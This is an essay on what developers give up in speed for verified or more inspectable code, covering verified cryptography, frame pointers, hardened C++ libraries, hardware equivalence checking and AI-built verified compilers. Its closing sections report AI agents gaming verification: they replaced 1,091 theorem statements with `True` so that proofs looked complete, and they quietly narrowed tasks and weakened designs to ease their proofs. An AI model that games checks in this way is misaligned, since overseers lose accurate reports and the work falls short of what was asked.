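Most developers ignored CompCert, but mainstream software has adopted verified code in one area, cryptography. Chrome, Firefox and Python all include verified cryptographic code. Other projects have accepted slightly slower programs in exchange for easier inspection or extra safety checks. These cases are the best evidence that ordinary developers will sometimes give something up for assurance, so it matters what they gave up in each case.

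### How Fiat-Crypto generates proved arithmetic

When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server agree on a secret key, usually by calculating with points on an elliptic curve. The two common curves are Curve25519 and P-256. The calculations use whole numbers of about 256 bits and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, which for Curve25519 is 2²⁵⁵ − 19.

A 64-bit processor can't hold such a number in one register, so programmers split it into several digits. A fast layout for Curve25519 uses five digits of 51 bits:

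x = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄

The unused bits in each register let the program delay carrying from one digit to the next. Experts used to write this code by hand, separately for each prime and type of processor, and it is easy to get wrong. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, describes Fiat-Crypto, a system that generates the code instead. In their slides, Erbsen and colleagues quote an exchange about OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A developer had found that comments in its P-256 code saying "doesn't overflow" were wrong, and the fix he sent was also wrong.

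Fiat-Crypto starts from a general algorithm, written in Coq, that works on lists of digits of any length. For addition, write ⌊a⌋ for the number that the list *a* represents. The theorem is then:

∀a, b. ⌊add(a, b)⌋ = ⌊a⌋ + ⌊b⌋

At this stage a digit can be arbitrarily large, so nothing can overflow and the proof takes only a couple of lines. Coq then carries out every step that doesn't depend on the actual numbers, which is called partial evaluation. If each number has three digits, all the list handling disappears and three additions remain:

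```
n1 = a1 + b1
n2 = a2 + b2
n3 = a3 + b3
```

Next, a small proved compiler works out how large each result can get and chooses a size for it. If `a1` and `b1` can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can reach 2³², which is one more than 32 bits can hold, so `n1` gets 64 bits. The system then prints the compiled code as C.

An ordinary compiler still has to translate that C, so it remains in the trusted computing base. When the team first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because GCC 7.1.1 had miscompiled it. They wanted to use a verified compiler but thought the existing ones didn't optimise well enough.

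### How proved code reached Chrome

BoringSSL is Google's version of OpenSSL, and Chrome, Android and most of Google's servers use it. For Curve25519 it used to have assembly code for 64-bit processors and a 32-bit version in C as a fallback. Erbsen and colleagues measured their code against the main alternatives on an Intel processor:

| Curve25519 code | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| Assembly formerly in BoringSSL | 151,586 |
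| Fiat-Crypto, 64-bit C | 152,195 |
| HACL*, another proved library, 64-bit C | 154,982 |
| Best-known handwritten 64-bit C | 168,502 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 32-bit C | 310,585 |
| Best-known handwritten 32-bit C | 529,812 |

The differences between the top three are too small to matter. Even the authors expected that a new compiler or processor could reorder them.

BoringSSL's maintainers replaced the 32-bit C first. Later, someone suggested speeding up some of the calculations with lookup tables. The maintainers had never thought it worthwhile to change the 64-bit assembly and review the result, but Fiat-Crypto let them generate a new C version themselves, without consulting its developers. The new version was more than twice as fast as the old one, and the assembly was no longer needed. Most of the speedup presumably came from the tables, which are handwritten, but the generator reduced the work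 enough to make the change worth trying.

The choice was less obvious for P-256, where the better of two Fiat-Crypto versions took 12% fewer cycles than OpenSSL's handwritten C when compiled with GCC but 17% more with Clang. The maintainers adopted it anyway, so they may have accepted a slowdown, depending on which compiler they used. They also generated a 32-bit version, which they had never bothered to write by hand.

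BoringSSL still kept the fastest P-256 code as an option for servers, where speed matters most and operators can patch new bugs quickly. That code is unverified assembly and takes roughly half as many cycles as Fiat-Crypto's. The comparison is useful because the same team had the same free proof in both cases. The team took the proved code when the speeds were similar, but kept the unproved code where switching would have halved the speed.

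Researchers have since tried to close this gap. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a program that searches for faster instruction sequences for P-256 and a verified checker that confirms each one is equivalent to Fiat-Crypto's code.

*Fiat Cryptography*, a set of slides by Fiat-Crypto's developers, estimates that probably over 95% of browsers' secure connections run Fiat-Crypto code. But BoringSSL adopted only parts of it. According to *GCD* (2026), BoringSSL still has a handwritten C routine for the extended greatest common divisor. Fiat-Crypto contains a proved version of the same algorithm, but nothing formally connects the two, so a later mistake in the C could go unnoticed.

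### HACL* in Firefox and Python

HACL* is a library of verified cryptography written in F*, a programming language designed for proofs, and then translated into C. It belongs to Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. Project Everest (2025) describes the project's goal as verified "drop-in" replacements for the software behind secure web connections.

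A drop-in replacement has to be about as fast as the original. HACL*'s predecessor included a verified P-256 implementation, but it was over 100 times slower than ordinary code. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) explains what HACL*'s developers had to do for Firefox, Linux and others to adopt their code. They wanted to write each algorithm once in a general form, which in C would normally mean looking up functions at run time. To avoid that overhead, their tool produces a specialised copy for each use, in C that looks like ordinary handwritten code.

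Python adopted code from HACL* later. Protzenko, one of HACL*'s developers, announced the change in April 2025 in a post titled *15,000 lines of verified cryptography now in Python*, and users got it with Python 3.14 that October. However, Python doesn't always run the verified code. For example, CPython, the standard version of Python, uses HACL* for HMAC (a method of checking that a message is authentic) only if OpenSSL's version is missing or disabled.

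### Amazon's faster proved assembly

Amazon went further and wrote proved code in assembly. Its s2n-bignum library does the large-number arithmetic in AWS-LC, the company's cryptographic library. AWS (2024) compared speeds on Graviton2, one of Amazon's own server processors:

| Operation | Per second before | Per second with s2n-bignum |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signature, 2,048-bit key | 299 | 496 |
| RSA signature, 4,096-bit key | 42 | 78 |
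| Curve25519 multiplication | 6,497 | 12,868 |

The code runs faster because of better algorithms and instructions chosen for that processor, not because of the proofs. Such code is hard to review, so the proofs help engineers optimize it safely. AWS calls this benefit "fearless performance optimization". Engineers can try aggressive changes because the proof will fail if they make a mistake.

Amazon's proofs also cover more than Fiat-Crypto's. According to a separate set of AWS slides (2024), the theorem for its Curve25519 routines is that running the exact bytes of the object code gives the same result as the mathematical specification. Users have to trust only the specification, the processor model and the proof assistant, HOL Light, and not a compiler.

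### Was speed the reason?

In nearly all these cases the proved code was about as fast as the code it replaced, or faster. Erbsen and colleagues say their early benchmarks helped convince BoringSSL's maintainers. Speed therefore seems to have been close to a requirement, but it doesn't explain why anyone looked for new code. The maintainers also liked having fewer bugs to worry about. *Using Formally Verified Post-Quantum Algorithms at Scale* (Bhargavan, Erbsen and colleagues, 2025) says that auditing elliptic-curve code is important but difficult, and that reviewers missed subtle bugs in well-known libraries.

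The price *P* was therefore close to zero, or negative if we count the saved review work. We can infer little about *a*, the value of auditability itself, from a purchase at that price. Most adopters didn't pay for the proofs either. American public research grants and a Google research award supported Fiat-Crypto, and Microsoft Research and its partners supported HACL*. Amazon did pay, since it employs the developer of HOL Light, but it also got much faster code.

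Cryptography is also unusually well suited to proof. Unlike a word processor, it has short routines, specifications that take a few lines of mathematics, and secrets that a single mistake can expose.

### Fedora's argument over frame pointers

Frame pointers are a better test of how much speed developers will give up for inspection, because they make almost every program slower. They exist mainly to help profilers, tools that interrupt a program many times a second and record which function is running and which functions called it. Engineers use these records to find out which functions take the most time.

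A program records its function calls in an area of memory called the stack. A frame pointer is a register that holds the address of the current function's part of the stack, where the program has saved the caller's frame pointer. A profiler can follow these addresses back, for example from `read_file` to `load_settings` to `main`. The program itself doesn't need them, because the compiler calculates how much of the stack each function uses.

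In 2004 GCC stopped producing frame pointers by default on 32-bit x86 processors. In *The Return of the Frame Pointers*, Gregg (2024) accepts that this made sense at the time, because those processors had only four general-purpose registers and the change freed a fifth. But compiler developers did the same on 64-bit processors, which had over a dozen registers. The gain was much smaller, and Linux profilers gave incomplete results for almost 20 years.

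Google, Meta and Netflix restored frame pointers on their own systems. Gregg, who did this at Netflix, found that frame pointers usually slowed programs by less than 1%. One service, with chains of over 1,000 nested calls, slowed by about 10%. Its developers kept frame pointers because the improvements they found by profiling outweighed the slowdown. In Gregg's experience, such improvements range from 5% to 500%.

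In June 2022, supporters proposed that Fedora, a free Linux distribution, build all its programs with frame pointers, so that people could profile a whole system without recompiling it. The decision would apply to everyone who used Fedora's software. Corbet (2023), in *Fedora's tempest in a stack frame*, reports measured slowdowns of 2.4% for compiling the Linux kernel, 2% for a test with the 3D graphics program Blender, and up to 10% for some Python programs.

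The compiler specialists at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, opposed the change. One supporter worried that benchmark websites would make Fedora look bad. Fedora's steering committee rejected the proposal in November 2022, but approved it by six votes to one in January 2023, after its supporters exempted Python. The committee had meanwhile accepted a security option that also slowed programs, which some people considered a double standard. Opponents complained that the second vote came at short notice after the holidays, and that big companies had got their way.

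Ubuntu and Arch Linux later made the same change. One developer says frame pointers helped him double the speed of an unfamiliar terminal library in about two weeks (*Frame Pointers in the Media*, 2024). But Makarov says in *Limitations of frame pointer unwinding* (Red Hat, 2024) that frame pointers are not a complete solution, and lists alternatives. Gregg also hopes for a method with less overhead, and guesses that Fedora and Ubuntu will drop frame pointers again by 2029.

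This is the clearest example so far of mainstream developers giving up speed for inspection. It also helps outsiders, because anyone can profile a Fedora program that someone else wrote and compiled. But most who wanted the change were looking for ways to make software faster, so they expected to get the lost speed back. A desktop user who never opens a profiler also loses the 1% or 2% of speed, and benefits only if someone else finds an improvement in a program he uses.

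### Google's hardened C++ library

Google has accepted a smaller slowdown for safety checks. Consider these two lines of C++:

```cpp
std::vector<int> v = {10, 20, 30};
int x = v[3];
```

C++ counts from zero, so the last element of a three-element list `v` is `v[2]`, and `v[3]` doesn't exist. Reading `v[3]` is undefined behaviour, and an ordinary library reads whatever is next in memory. An attacker may be able to use such a mistake to steal data. The hardened version of libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, compares the index with the length of the list and stops the program if the index is too large.

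Google (2024) reports introducing the hardened library over several months, starting with a few services. The library's checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 more each year. They also disrupted an exercise in which Google's security staff were attacking its systems. In slides published by LLVM (2025), a Google engineer reports an average slowdown of 0.3% across Google's services and a 30% reduction in one common type of crash. These figures all come from Google, and outsiders can't check them.

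For the company in the previous section that spends $1 million a year on servers, a 0.3% slowdown would cost about $3,000 a year, compared with $260,000 for CompCert's 26% slowdown. The checks would pay for themselves even if they prevented only an occasional crash.

Keeping the slowdown small took work. LLVM's developers already had a reason to make bounds checks fast, because some languages always perform them, and Apple had written an efficient version of the hardened library. Google also used profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses recordings of real runs to decide which code to make fastest. Its engineers contributed a fix that reduced the slowdown from 0.35% to 0.3%. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes this performance work as necessary for the change.

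Hardening makes Google's programs more reliable without giving outsiders more to inspect. It is evidence of what a company will pay for safety, which isn't quite the same as auditability.

### The 5 to 10% rule

*SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) examined why developers used so few of the many defences that researchers had invented against memory attacks. It concluded that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption. Some in the field put the limit at 5%, including Microsoft in the rules of a contest for new defences.

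The paper's evidence is a comparison of about a dozen techniques. Those in use all had an average overhead of 0%, including stack cookies, secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten part of the stack. The unused defence with the lowest overhead, 5% on average, was the shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of each function's return address. No technique fell between 0% and 5%, so the data fit an adoption limit of 1% as well as one of 5%. According to the paper, developers adopt only defences with negligible overhead.

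Many of the unused defences also didn't work with existing libraries, which would have discouraged software developers even if the defences hadn't slowed programs down. The overheads are only rough estimates, because most came from the defences' own developers, who tested different programs on different machines.

The clearest case is address randomisation, which moves a program's parts around in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. On 32-bit Linux, most distributions randomised the libraries but left the main program in a fixed place, because moving it would have made programs about 10% slower. The later cases mostly fit the rule too. Hardened libc++ and frame pointers each slow typical programs by less than 5%, and Fedora left frame pointers out of Python, which they could slow by up to 10%.

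### Comparing the prices

The table puts these cases beside two from earlier sections. The prices are not exactly comparable, because some come from single routines and others from whole systems.

| Case | Price in speed | Benefit | Who gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat-Crypto for Curve25519 | None | Fewer bugs, less review | Maintainers and users | Adopted |
| Fiat-Crypto instead of P-256 C code | 12% faster to 17% slower, depending on compiler | Fewer bugs, less review | Maintainers and users | Adopted |
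| Fiat-Crypto instead of P-256 assembly | About half the speed | Fewer bugs | Server operators | Assembly kept as an option |
| s2n-bignum | None; large gains | Safe optimisation | Amazon and its customers | Adopted |
| Hardened libc++ | 0.3% | Fewer crashes and attacks | Google and its users | Adopted |
| Frame pointers in Fedora | About 1–2%; up to 10% for Python | Profiling | Developers and server operators | Adopted, except for Python |
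| Frame pointers in one Netflix service | 10% | Profiling | The team running it | Adopted |
| Full address randomisation on 32-bit Linux | 10% | Protection from attacks | Users | Refused by most distributions |
| CompCert instead of GCC at level 2 | 12–26% on small tests | No bugs in the proved stages | Developers and users | Refused by most |
| Unoptimised code at Airbus | 22.5% longer worst-case time | Certification | Airbus and regulators | Adopted |

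Changes that no rule required often succeeded if they slowed typical programs by about 2% or less, and usually failed if they slowed them by 10% or more. There are too few cases in between to locate the limit. A small slowdown isn't enough to ensure adoption, since developers of programs like SQLite mostly ignore CompCert even though it might slow their programs by only 1%. People may also accept a large slowdown if they get the benefit themselves, as at Netflix.

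These cases are not a random sample. Engineers like to write about changes that worked, and a proposal that failed over a 1% slowdown may be recorded only on a mailing list. The table therefore probably overstates how often changes with small slowdowns are accepted. A fairer test would take every change to compiler options that Fedora considered over ten years, approved or not, and compare the measured slowdowns with the committee's votes.

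## Why do chip makers check every transformation of a design?

Chip makers routinely ask for proof that their tools have transformed a design correctly, while few software developers have ever asked for such proof from a compiler. The tools rewrite a circuit many times before a factory makes it. A separate program, an equivalence checker, proves that the new circuit computes the same function as the old one. This is translation validation applied to hardware. In *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues call such a proof "virtually a must" in commercial design. Most of them work for Synopsys, which sells both the tools that rewrite circuits and the equivalence checkers.

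### From a readable description to gates

Engineers describe a chip at register-transfer level, or RTL. A register is a small memory cell, and all registers on the same clock update together, once per tick. Logic gates sit between the registers, and their outputs depend only on their current inputs. An RTL description names the registers and gives the value each one should store at the next tick. Engineers divide it into modules so that colleagues can follow it.

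This is a small burglar alarm in Verilog, a common hardware language:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
    armed_r  <= armed;
    door_r   <= door;
    window_r <= window;
    alarm    <= (armed_r & door_r) | (armed_r & window_r);
end
```

Here `&` means "and" and `|` means "or". On each tick, the first three registers store the current readings. The fourth stores whether the alarm should sound, based on the readings from one tick earlier.

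A synthesis tool turns the description into a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them. A literal translation of the last line needs three gates. But `armed_r` appears in it twice, so the tool can factor it out and use only two:

```
n1         = OR(door_r, window_r)
next alarm = AND(armed_r, n1)
```

A real tool does this to millions of gates and often removes the boundaries between modules. Hardly anyone could read the resulting netlist, so engineers rely on the check instead.

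### Matching registers and comparing the logic

According to *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014), the most common use of equivalence checking is to compare a netlist with the RTL it came from. The checker first matches registers between the two versions. In this example the matches are obvious because all four registers exist in both.

The checker then compares the logic that feeds each pair. The first three pairs store the same inputs in both versions. For `alarm`, the checker asks a logic solver whether any values of the three registers make these two formulas differ:

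(armed_r ∧ door_r) ∨ (armed_r ∧ window_r)

armed_r ∧ (door_r ∨ window_r)

Both formulas give 0 when `armed_r` is 0 and `door_r ∨ window_r` when it is 1, so they always agree and the circuit passes. If the synthesis tool had wrongly used an AND gate for `n1`, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as an armed alarm with the door open and the window shut.

The checker never has to follow the circuit from one tick to the next. Write *s* for the contents of all the registers, *x* for the inputs, and *f* and *g* for the rules by which the two circuits calculate their next contents. If both circuits start with the same contents, and

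∀s, x: f(s, x) = g(s, x)

then they still have the same contents after one tick, and therefore after two, and so on. This is combinational equivalence checking. It scales well because the checker can deal with each register separately.

Like CompCert's proof, this check can't find mistakes in the source. If the engineer forgot the window sensor, the netlist will lack it too and still pass. Hardware also has something like undefined behaviour. Designers can mark a value as X, which lets the synthesis tool choose 0 or 1. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, warns that using X to save power can leave a block open to malicious changes.

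### Why retiming breaks the match

Each clock tick must last long enough for signals to get through the slowest stretch of logic between two registers. Suppose each gate in the alarm takes one nanosecond. The path from `door_r` to `alarm` goes through two gates, so a tick must last at least two nanoseconds. There are no gates before `door_r`.

Retiming moves registers to even out such paths. Here the tool can move the OR gate in front of the registers and store its result in a new register, `either_r`, which replaces `door_r` and `window_r`:

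```
next armed_r  = armed
next either_r = OR(door, window)
next alarm    = AND(armed_r, either_r)
```

Each path now has at most one gate, so the clock can run twice as fast (ignoring the registers' own delays). The circuit also needs one fewer register. If the registers start with suitable values, `alarm` has the same value as before on every tick.

But `door_r` and `window_r` no longer have partners. A checker that compares the logic for `alarm` would treat `either_r` as free to take any value, and would report a difference when the door is open and `either_r` is 0. The real circuit can never get into that state. To rule it out, the checker needs a fact about the circuit's history:

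either_r = door_r ∨ window_r

Given this fact, the proof is easy. The equation holds at the start if every register begins at 0. Each tick preserves it because both sides become door ∨ window. The checker can then replace `either_r` with door_r ∨ window_r, and the two formulas for `alarm` match again.

Such facts are hard to find in a large circuit. Sequential equivalence checking, which handles changes like this one, has to consider which states a circuit can reach. A block with 100 one-bit registers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If a tool retimes and re-optimises a circuit without limit and keeps no record of what it did, checking the result is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

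### How much performance did designers give up?

Sharma, Hasteer and Krishnaswamy wrote in 2006 that design teams traditionally frowned on retiming and similar changes because gaining confidence in them took so much work. They were promoting sequential checkers, which they said made that work trivial, so they had some reason to exaggerate the reluctance.

Makers of the fastest chips seem to have been less reluctant to move registers. In *Retiming Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Kahne and Abadir describe designers who produced many versions of a block to meet its timing target, and traditionally tested each with random inputs. *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, by Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues at IBM, reports that high-end designs required various sequential changes for speed, power, debugging and testing. Where speed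 mattered enough, then, designers moved registers and accepted the weaker evidence of random tests until better checkers arrived. They could also retime the RTL by hand so that the netlist matched the new RTL register for register, but someone still had to check the new RTL against the old.

Automatic tools were more restricted. Testa and colleagues say that combinational synthesis, which leaves the registers unchanged, is the most popular kind in commercial design and often the only one used. They attribute this to the checkers, which handle combinational changes well and sequential ones badly. Retiming is one of the few sequential changes with special support. The patent *Transformation of IC designs for formal verification* describes earlier methods that tried to undo the retiming before comparing the two circuits, which worked only if the circuits still had a similar structure. It also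 calls the sequential checkers of its time "not scalable to practical circuit designs".

Testa and colleagues then measured some of the savings the industry had been missing. They built a synthesis flow that uses facts about reachable states, for example to merge two registers that always hold the same value. Compared with a standard commercial flow, it reduced area by 2.0% and power by 1.9% on average across ten commercial designs, with little change in timing. The largest savings were 3.6% in area and 5.4% in power.

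These figures measure fairly directly the performance given up for checkability, because the usual checker could not verify the new optimisations. However, they come from a company with a product to sell and cover only the optimisations its engineers tried. They also provide little evidence about speed, since the new flow mainly targeted area and power. How much speed designers lost by avoiding retiming is harder to establish. The loss probably varied a lot, because retiming helps only where long and short paths lie next to each other.

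Making chips even 2% smaller can save a lot of money. Testa and colleagues cite a price of $20,000 for a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips, in a recent manufacturing process. A company that buys 10,000 wafers a year pays $200 million, so making its chips 2% smaller could save it about $4 million a year. Companies have been missing savings of about that size, perhaps without knowing it, because their tools did not offer the option.

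### Hints for the checker

The restriction has eased mainly because synthesis tools now give the checker information about what they changed. The 2020 patent *Providing guidance to an equivalence checker when a design contains retimed registers* applies this method, which is credible compilation, to retiming. In the alarm, the synthesis tool would supply the equation for `either_r` as the certificate, and the checker would only have to confirm it.

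In Testa and colleagues' flow, a combinational checker handles most of the circuit and calls a sequential one only for the regions that the synthesis tool marks. The checker must independently confirm every hint from the synthesis tool before using it, so a wrong hint can't by itself get a faulty circuit accepted. All ten designs passed with no inconclusive results, and the sequential optimisation added only 1.2% to the flow's running time.

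The designers of this flow still limited the optimiser to make verification easier. The optimiser can look across several modules at once, but it never merges gates from different modules. Each module also belongs to only one group, partly to keep the verification problem small. The process therefore keeps some of the original modular structure, even where a more thorough merger might save more.

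Other sequential changes, such as clock gating, became checkable earlier. Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock for registers that don't need to update. Savoj, Berthelot and colleagues proved that many such changes need only a combinational check. Their method worked on all six large industrial examples, while a conventional sequential checker finished only three. *Sequential Equivalence Check beyond Clock Gating Verification*, a set of slides by Samsung and Synopsys engineers Feng, Chen and Li, treats clock gating as the established use of sequential checking and then covers others. General sequential optimisation is much newer, since Testa and colleagues describe theirs as the first industrial flow to combine it with scalable checking.

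### What a faulty chip costs its maker

Most chip makers check every transformation without a regulator telling them to. Safety standards cover some chips, such as those in cars, but equivalence checking is normal far beyond those markets, most likely because mistakes are expensive.

A factory prints a circuit onto silicon using a set of patterned plates called masks. If the circuit is wrong, the maker usually has to correct the design, buy at least some new masks and wait for new chips, which the industry calls a respin. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts the price of a mask set for a 3-nanometre process at tens of millions of dollars. Siemens sells verification tools, so it gains when customers worry about respins, but chip makers seem to worry too. SemiWiki reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants the first version of each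 design to go straight to production and has said that "re-spins get you fired".

Mistakes cost more once customers have the chips. In 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. Intel could not repair the circuit in processors it had already sold, so it offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million. A software company with a similar error could have sent out a corrected version, and its licence would probably have excluded most of its liability.

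Still, respins are common. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on chips got their design right the first time, down from 14.4% in 2024. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers plan for up to four respins. He also said that 70% of respins involve design errors caused by changes to the specification. Equivalence checking cannot catch those errors, because the RTL itself is wrong.

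So there is a limit to what makers will pay to avoid a respin. Suppose a respin costs $30 million in masks. Counting only that cost, the company with the $200 million wafer bill should give up its $4 million saving only if the unchecked optimisation would raise the chance of a respin by more than about 13 percentage points. A late launch or a recall could make a much smaller risk unacceptable. But a company that expects a respin anyway may be able to fix a synthesis error in the same round.

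The check also takes engineers little work, so even a modest reduction in risk can justify it. The RTL they have already written serves as the specification, and a failed comparison gives them a counterexample that helps them find the fault.

### Why fewer teams prove properties

Property checking, another formal method, requires more of its users. Engineers write down something that should always be true, such as "the alarm never sounds unless it is armed", and a tool tries to prove it. This can reveal errors in the RTL that equivalence checking would miss.

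SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that, in the 2022 round of the Siemens survey, teams used property checking on 35% of chip designs and automatic formal checks, which come with ready-made properties, on 32%. Siemens EDA says that use of property checking had grown by 4.2% a year since 2012 and use of automatic checks by 6%, and that property checking was significantly more common on designs of over 10 million gates. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of reported formal use to ready-made checks. It adds that consultants such as Axiomise say companies get much less from formal methods than they could.

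The survey has weaknesses besides its sponsor. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers, Wilson Research Group ran the survey, and participants came from industry lists. But Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that from 2024 participants came through a sample provider, and warns against exact comparisons with earlier years. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the 2026 round had 320 participants from chip projects, and cautions against reading its results as evidence of causes.

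The gap between the two methods is still too large to be an artifact of the survey. Chip makers face the same respin costs in both cases, and RTL errors appear to cause more respins than faulty synthesis does. Based on the cost of mistakes alone, property checking should be at least as common as equivalence checking. Only about a third of designs used it, probably because somebody has to decide what to prove and write it down. Simulation is also a better substitute for property checking than for equivalence checking, since engineers can test the RTL directly for the behaviour they want.

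Chip makers therefore check their tools' work voluntarily when they would pay for an error themselves and the check is nearly automatic. In the earlier notation, *r* includes the respins avoided and *P* is low, so we can infer little from their choice about *a*, the value of auditability itself. The maker also runs the check for its own use. A customer who buys the finished chip normally gets neither the RTL nor the netlist, so can't repeat the comparison. The same check would work on a circuit optimised by an AI system, but outsiders could rely on it only if the maker let them see both versions or trusted someone else to compare them.

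## Has AI lowered the cost of verification?

Developers made nearly all the choices described so far when proofs depended on scarce specialists. If AI systems can write proofs cheaply, a developer who refused verification ten years ago might accept it now, and past refusals would be less useful for predicting future ones. In 2026 several groups tried using AI to write proofs for new compilers and for existing verified software.

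### A verified compiler in 34 days

The most complete new system is Axon, the compiler that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote with Rinard as its only supervisor. The agent wrote both the code and the proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

Axon compiles a simple language inspired by Fortran. Programs can use numbers, true-or-false values, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but can't define procedures. Rinard argues that such limits may not matter once AI agents write most programs, because an agent can translate richer constructs into simple ones.

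The agent proved the basic translation into assembly but used credible compilation for the optimisations. If the proved checker rejects an optimisation's certificate, the compiler discards the result and keeps the code it had before.

This protected Axon from a mistake in an optimisation that moves constants out of loops. An early version treated any variable set to a constant inside a loop as keeping that value throughout, which is wrong if the loop sets `x` to 1 and later to 2. The checker rejected the optimisation for such loops and accepted it for the others, so the bug could leave programs slower but not make them incorrect.

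Rinard measured Axon on the Livermore benchmarks, 24 small numerical programs. On average, its optimised code ran more than five times as fast as its unoptimised code, but took about 2.18 times as long as code from gfortran, GCC's Fortran compiler, at optimisation level 2. Part of the gap arises because Axon's code checks array bounds and gfortran's doesn't. Compiling was also slow, taking 103 seconds in the worst case, compared with 0.14 for gfortran. Although Axon was cheap to prove correct, its users would lose far more speed than the 12% to 26% that CompCert's users lose on small C programs.

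### Proving an optimisation or checking its result

For his comparison of proving with checking, Rinard counted the agent's active time, the tokens it generated (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and the prompts he typed:

| Optimisation | Active time, checked | Active time, proved | Tokens, checked | Tokens, proved | Prompts, checked | Prompts, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 0.49 million | 12.27 million | 1 | 21 |
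| Adding removal of dead assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 1.86 million | 16.35 million | 7 | 37 |
| Constant propagation | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 1.75 million | 17.86 million | 15 | 59 |

Proving took about 20 times as much active time as checking for the first optimisation and about 8 times as much for the other two, hence the rough figure of ten. But the checked versions needed improvements to the shared checker, and the agent had to repair the checker's own proof each time. This work added 3 hours 55 minutes and 7 million tokens, and including it lowers the ratio to between 3.5 and 4.3. Later optimisations can reuse the improved checker, so checking should gain a larger advantage as a compiler grows.

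Rinard expects the gap to be wider for complicated optimisations such as register allocation. Still, even the most laborious of the three proofs took the agent less than ten hours. At that speed, a developer can routinely prove small optimisations correct, although checking them takes less effort.

### How the agent made its proofs easier

The agent repeatedly narrowed the task when it had to prove something. Consider this program:

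```
x = 5
print x
x = 7
x = 9
print x
```

The assignment `x = 7` is dead because the program overwrites the value before reading it. But an early proved version deleted an assignment only if nothing in the program read the variable, so it would have kept `x = 7` because `print x` reads `x`. The narrower rule is easier to prove safe because the order of the instructions doesn't matter.

The same version handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment, and replaced dead assignments with instructions that do nothing instead of removing them. For unreachable code, the agent first replaced each unreachable instruction with a halt instruction, so that no jump would need a new target. Rinard had to tell the agent to lift these limits, which took several sessions.

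The agent also chose slow algorithms. To find dead assignments, a compiler works out which values the program may still read. The agent's proved version swept through the whole program repeatedly until nothing changed. A faster method keeps a list of the instructions that a change could affect and revisits only those. The sweeps are easier to reason about because a final sweep without changes shows that the answer is stable, whereas using the list requires a proof that it never misses an instruction. Switching to the list made this analysis 137 times faster on average. The first proved version of constant propagation was so slow on the larger programs that Rinard considered it essentially unusable.

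All of these shortcuts came with valid proofs, so a customer who asked only whether the proof was complete would not have noticed them. AI had reduced the labour of proving, but without supervision a weaker product would have offset part of the saving. The price of auditability therefore depends on having someone who can recognise a poor design even when its proof is correct. Credible compilation reduces this problem because the optimiser can use any algorithm. In Axon, the agent devised and tested a new register allocation rule in under an hour. The rule made programs up to 1.85 times as fast and required no change to any proof.

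### Is 34 days comparable with person-years?

CompCert took six person-years, and seL4's first correctness proof took 11. Axon has about 5,700 lines of function definitions that can be reasoned about in Lean. That is roughly 170 lines for each day of the project, compared with an average of about three lines of C a day for the seL4 proof.

The comparison favors the agent because CompCert handles nearly all of C and several processor families, while Axon handles a much smaller language and one processor. Rinard also thinks the agent's training data almost certainly included the earlier verified compilers, so the agent could reuse techniques that people had spent years inventing.

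The two compilers have also had different amounts of scrutiny. An outsider who wanted to rely on Axon's proofs would have to read about 1,900 lines that no proof covers: 200 that define the source language, 500 that describe the processor, and the rest that read programs and print assembly. That is 5% of the project's 38,000 lines, most of which are proofs. But Rinard says he only scanned the unproved parts and found them broadly plausible.

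He does report one mismatch between Axon's processor model and the real processor. The model treats a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations and rounds after each, while the real processor rounds once. The results can differ slightly, and the correctness proof can't detect this because it relies on the model. An aviation or nuclear supplier would have to investigate such differences, test the unproved parts and persuade an authority. MTU and Airbus paid for that kind of work on CompCert, and the 34 days include very little of it.

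### Moving CompCert from Coq to Lean

Wang and colleagues' project is a closer comparison because it keeps CompCert's language and main theorem. One expert directed many AI agents in parallel, and in about six weeks they rebuilt the compiler's verified core and completed all 4,908 proofs on their list. The expert suggested a technical solution in only three of 1,071 messages and used the rest to assign work, ask questions or approve results.

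The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens, mostly to reread material. At an assumed average price of 50 cents per million tokens, the port would have cost about $42,000 plus the expert's time, a small fraction of the cost of several person-years of specialist work.

But the agents were translating from CompCert's existing definitions, theorem statements and finished proofs, and they still made a serious mistake. The first audit found that they had replaced 1,091 statements with `True`. `True` is trivial to prove in Lean, so those theorems would have looked finished while guaranteeing nothing. The build hadn't exposed the problem, partly because it left out the translated files.

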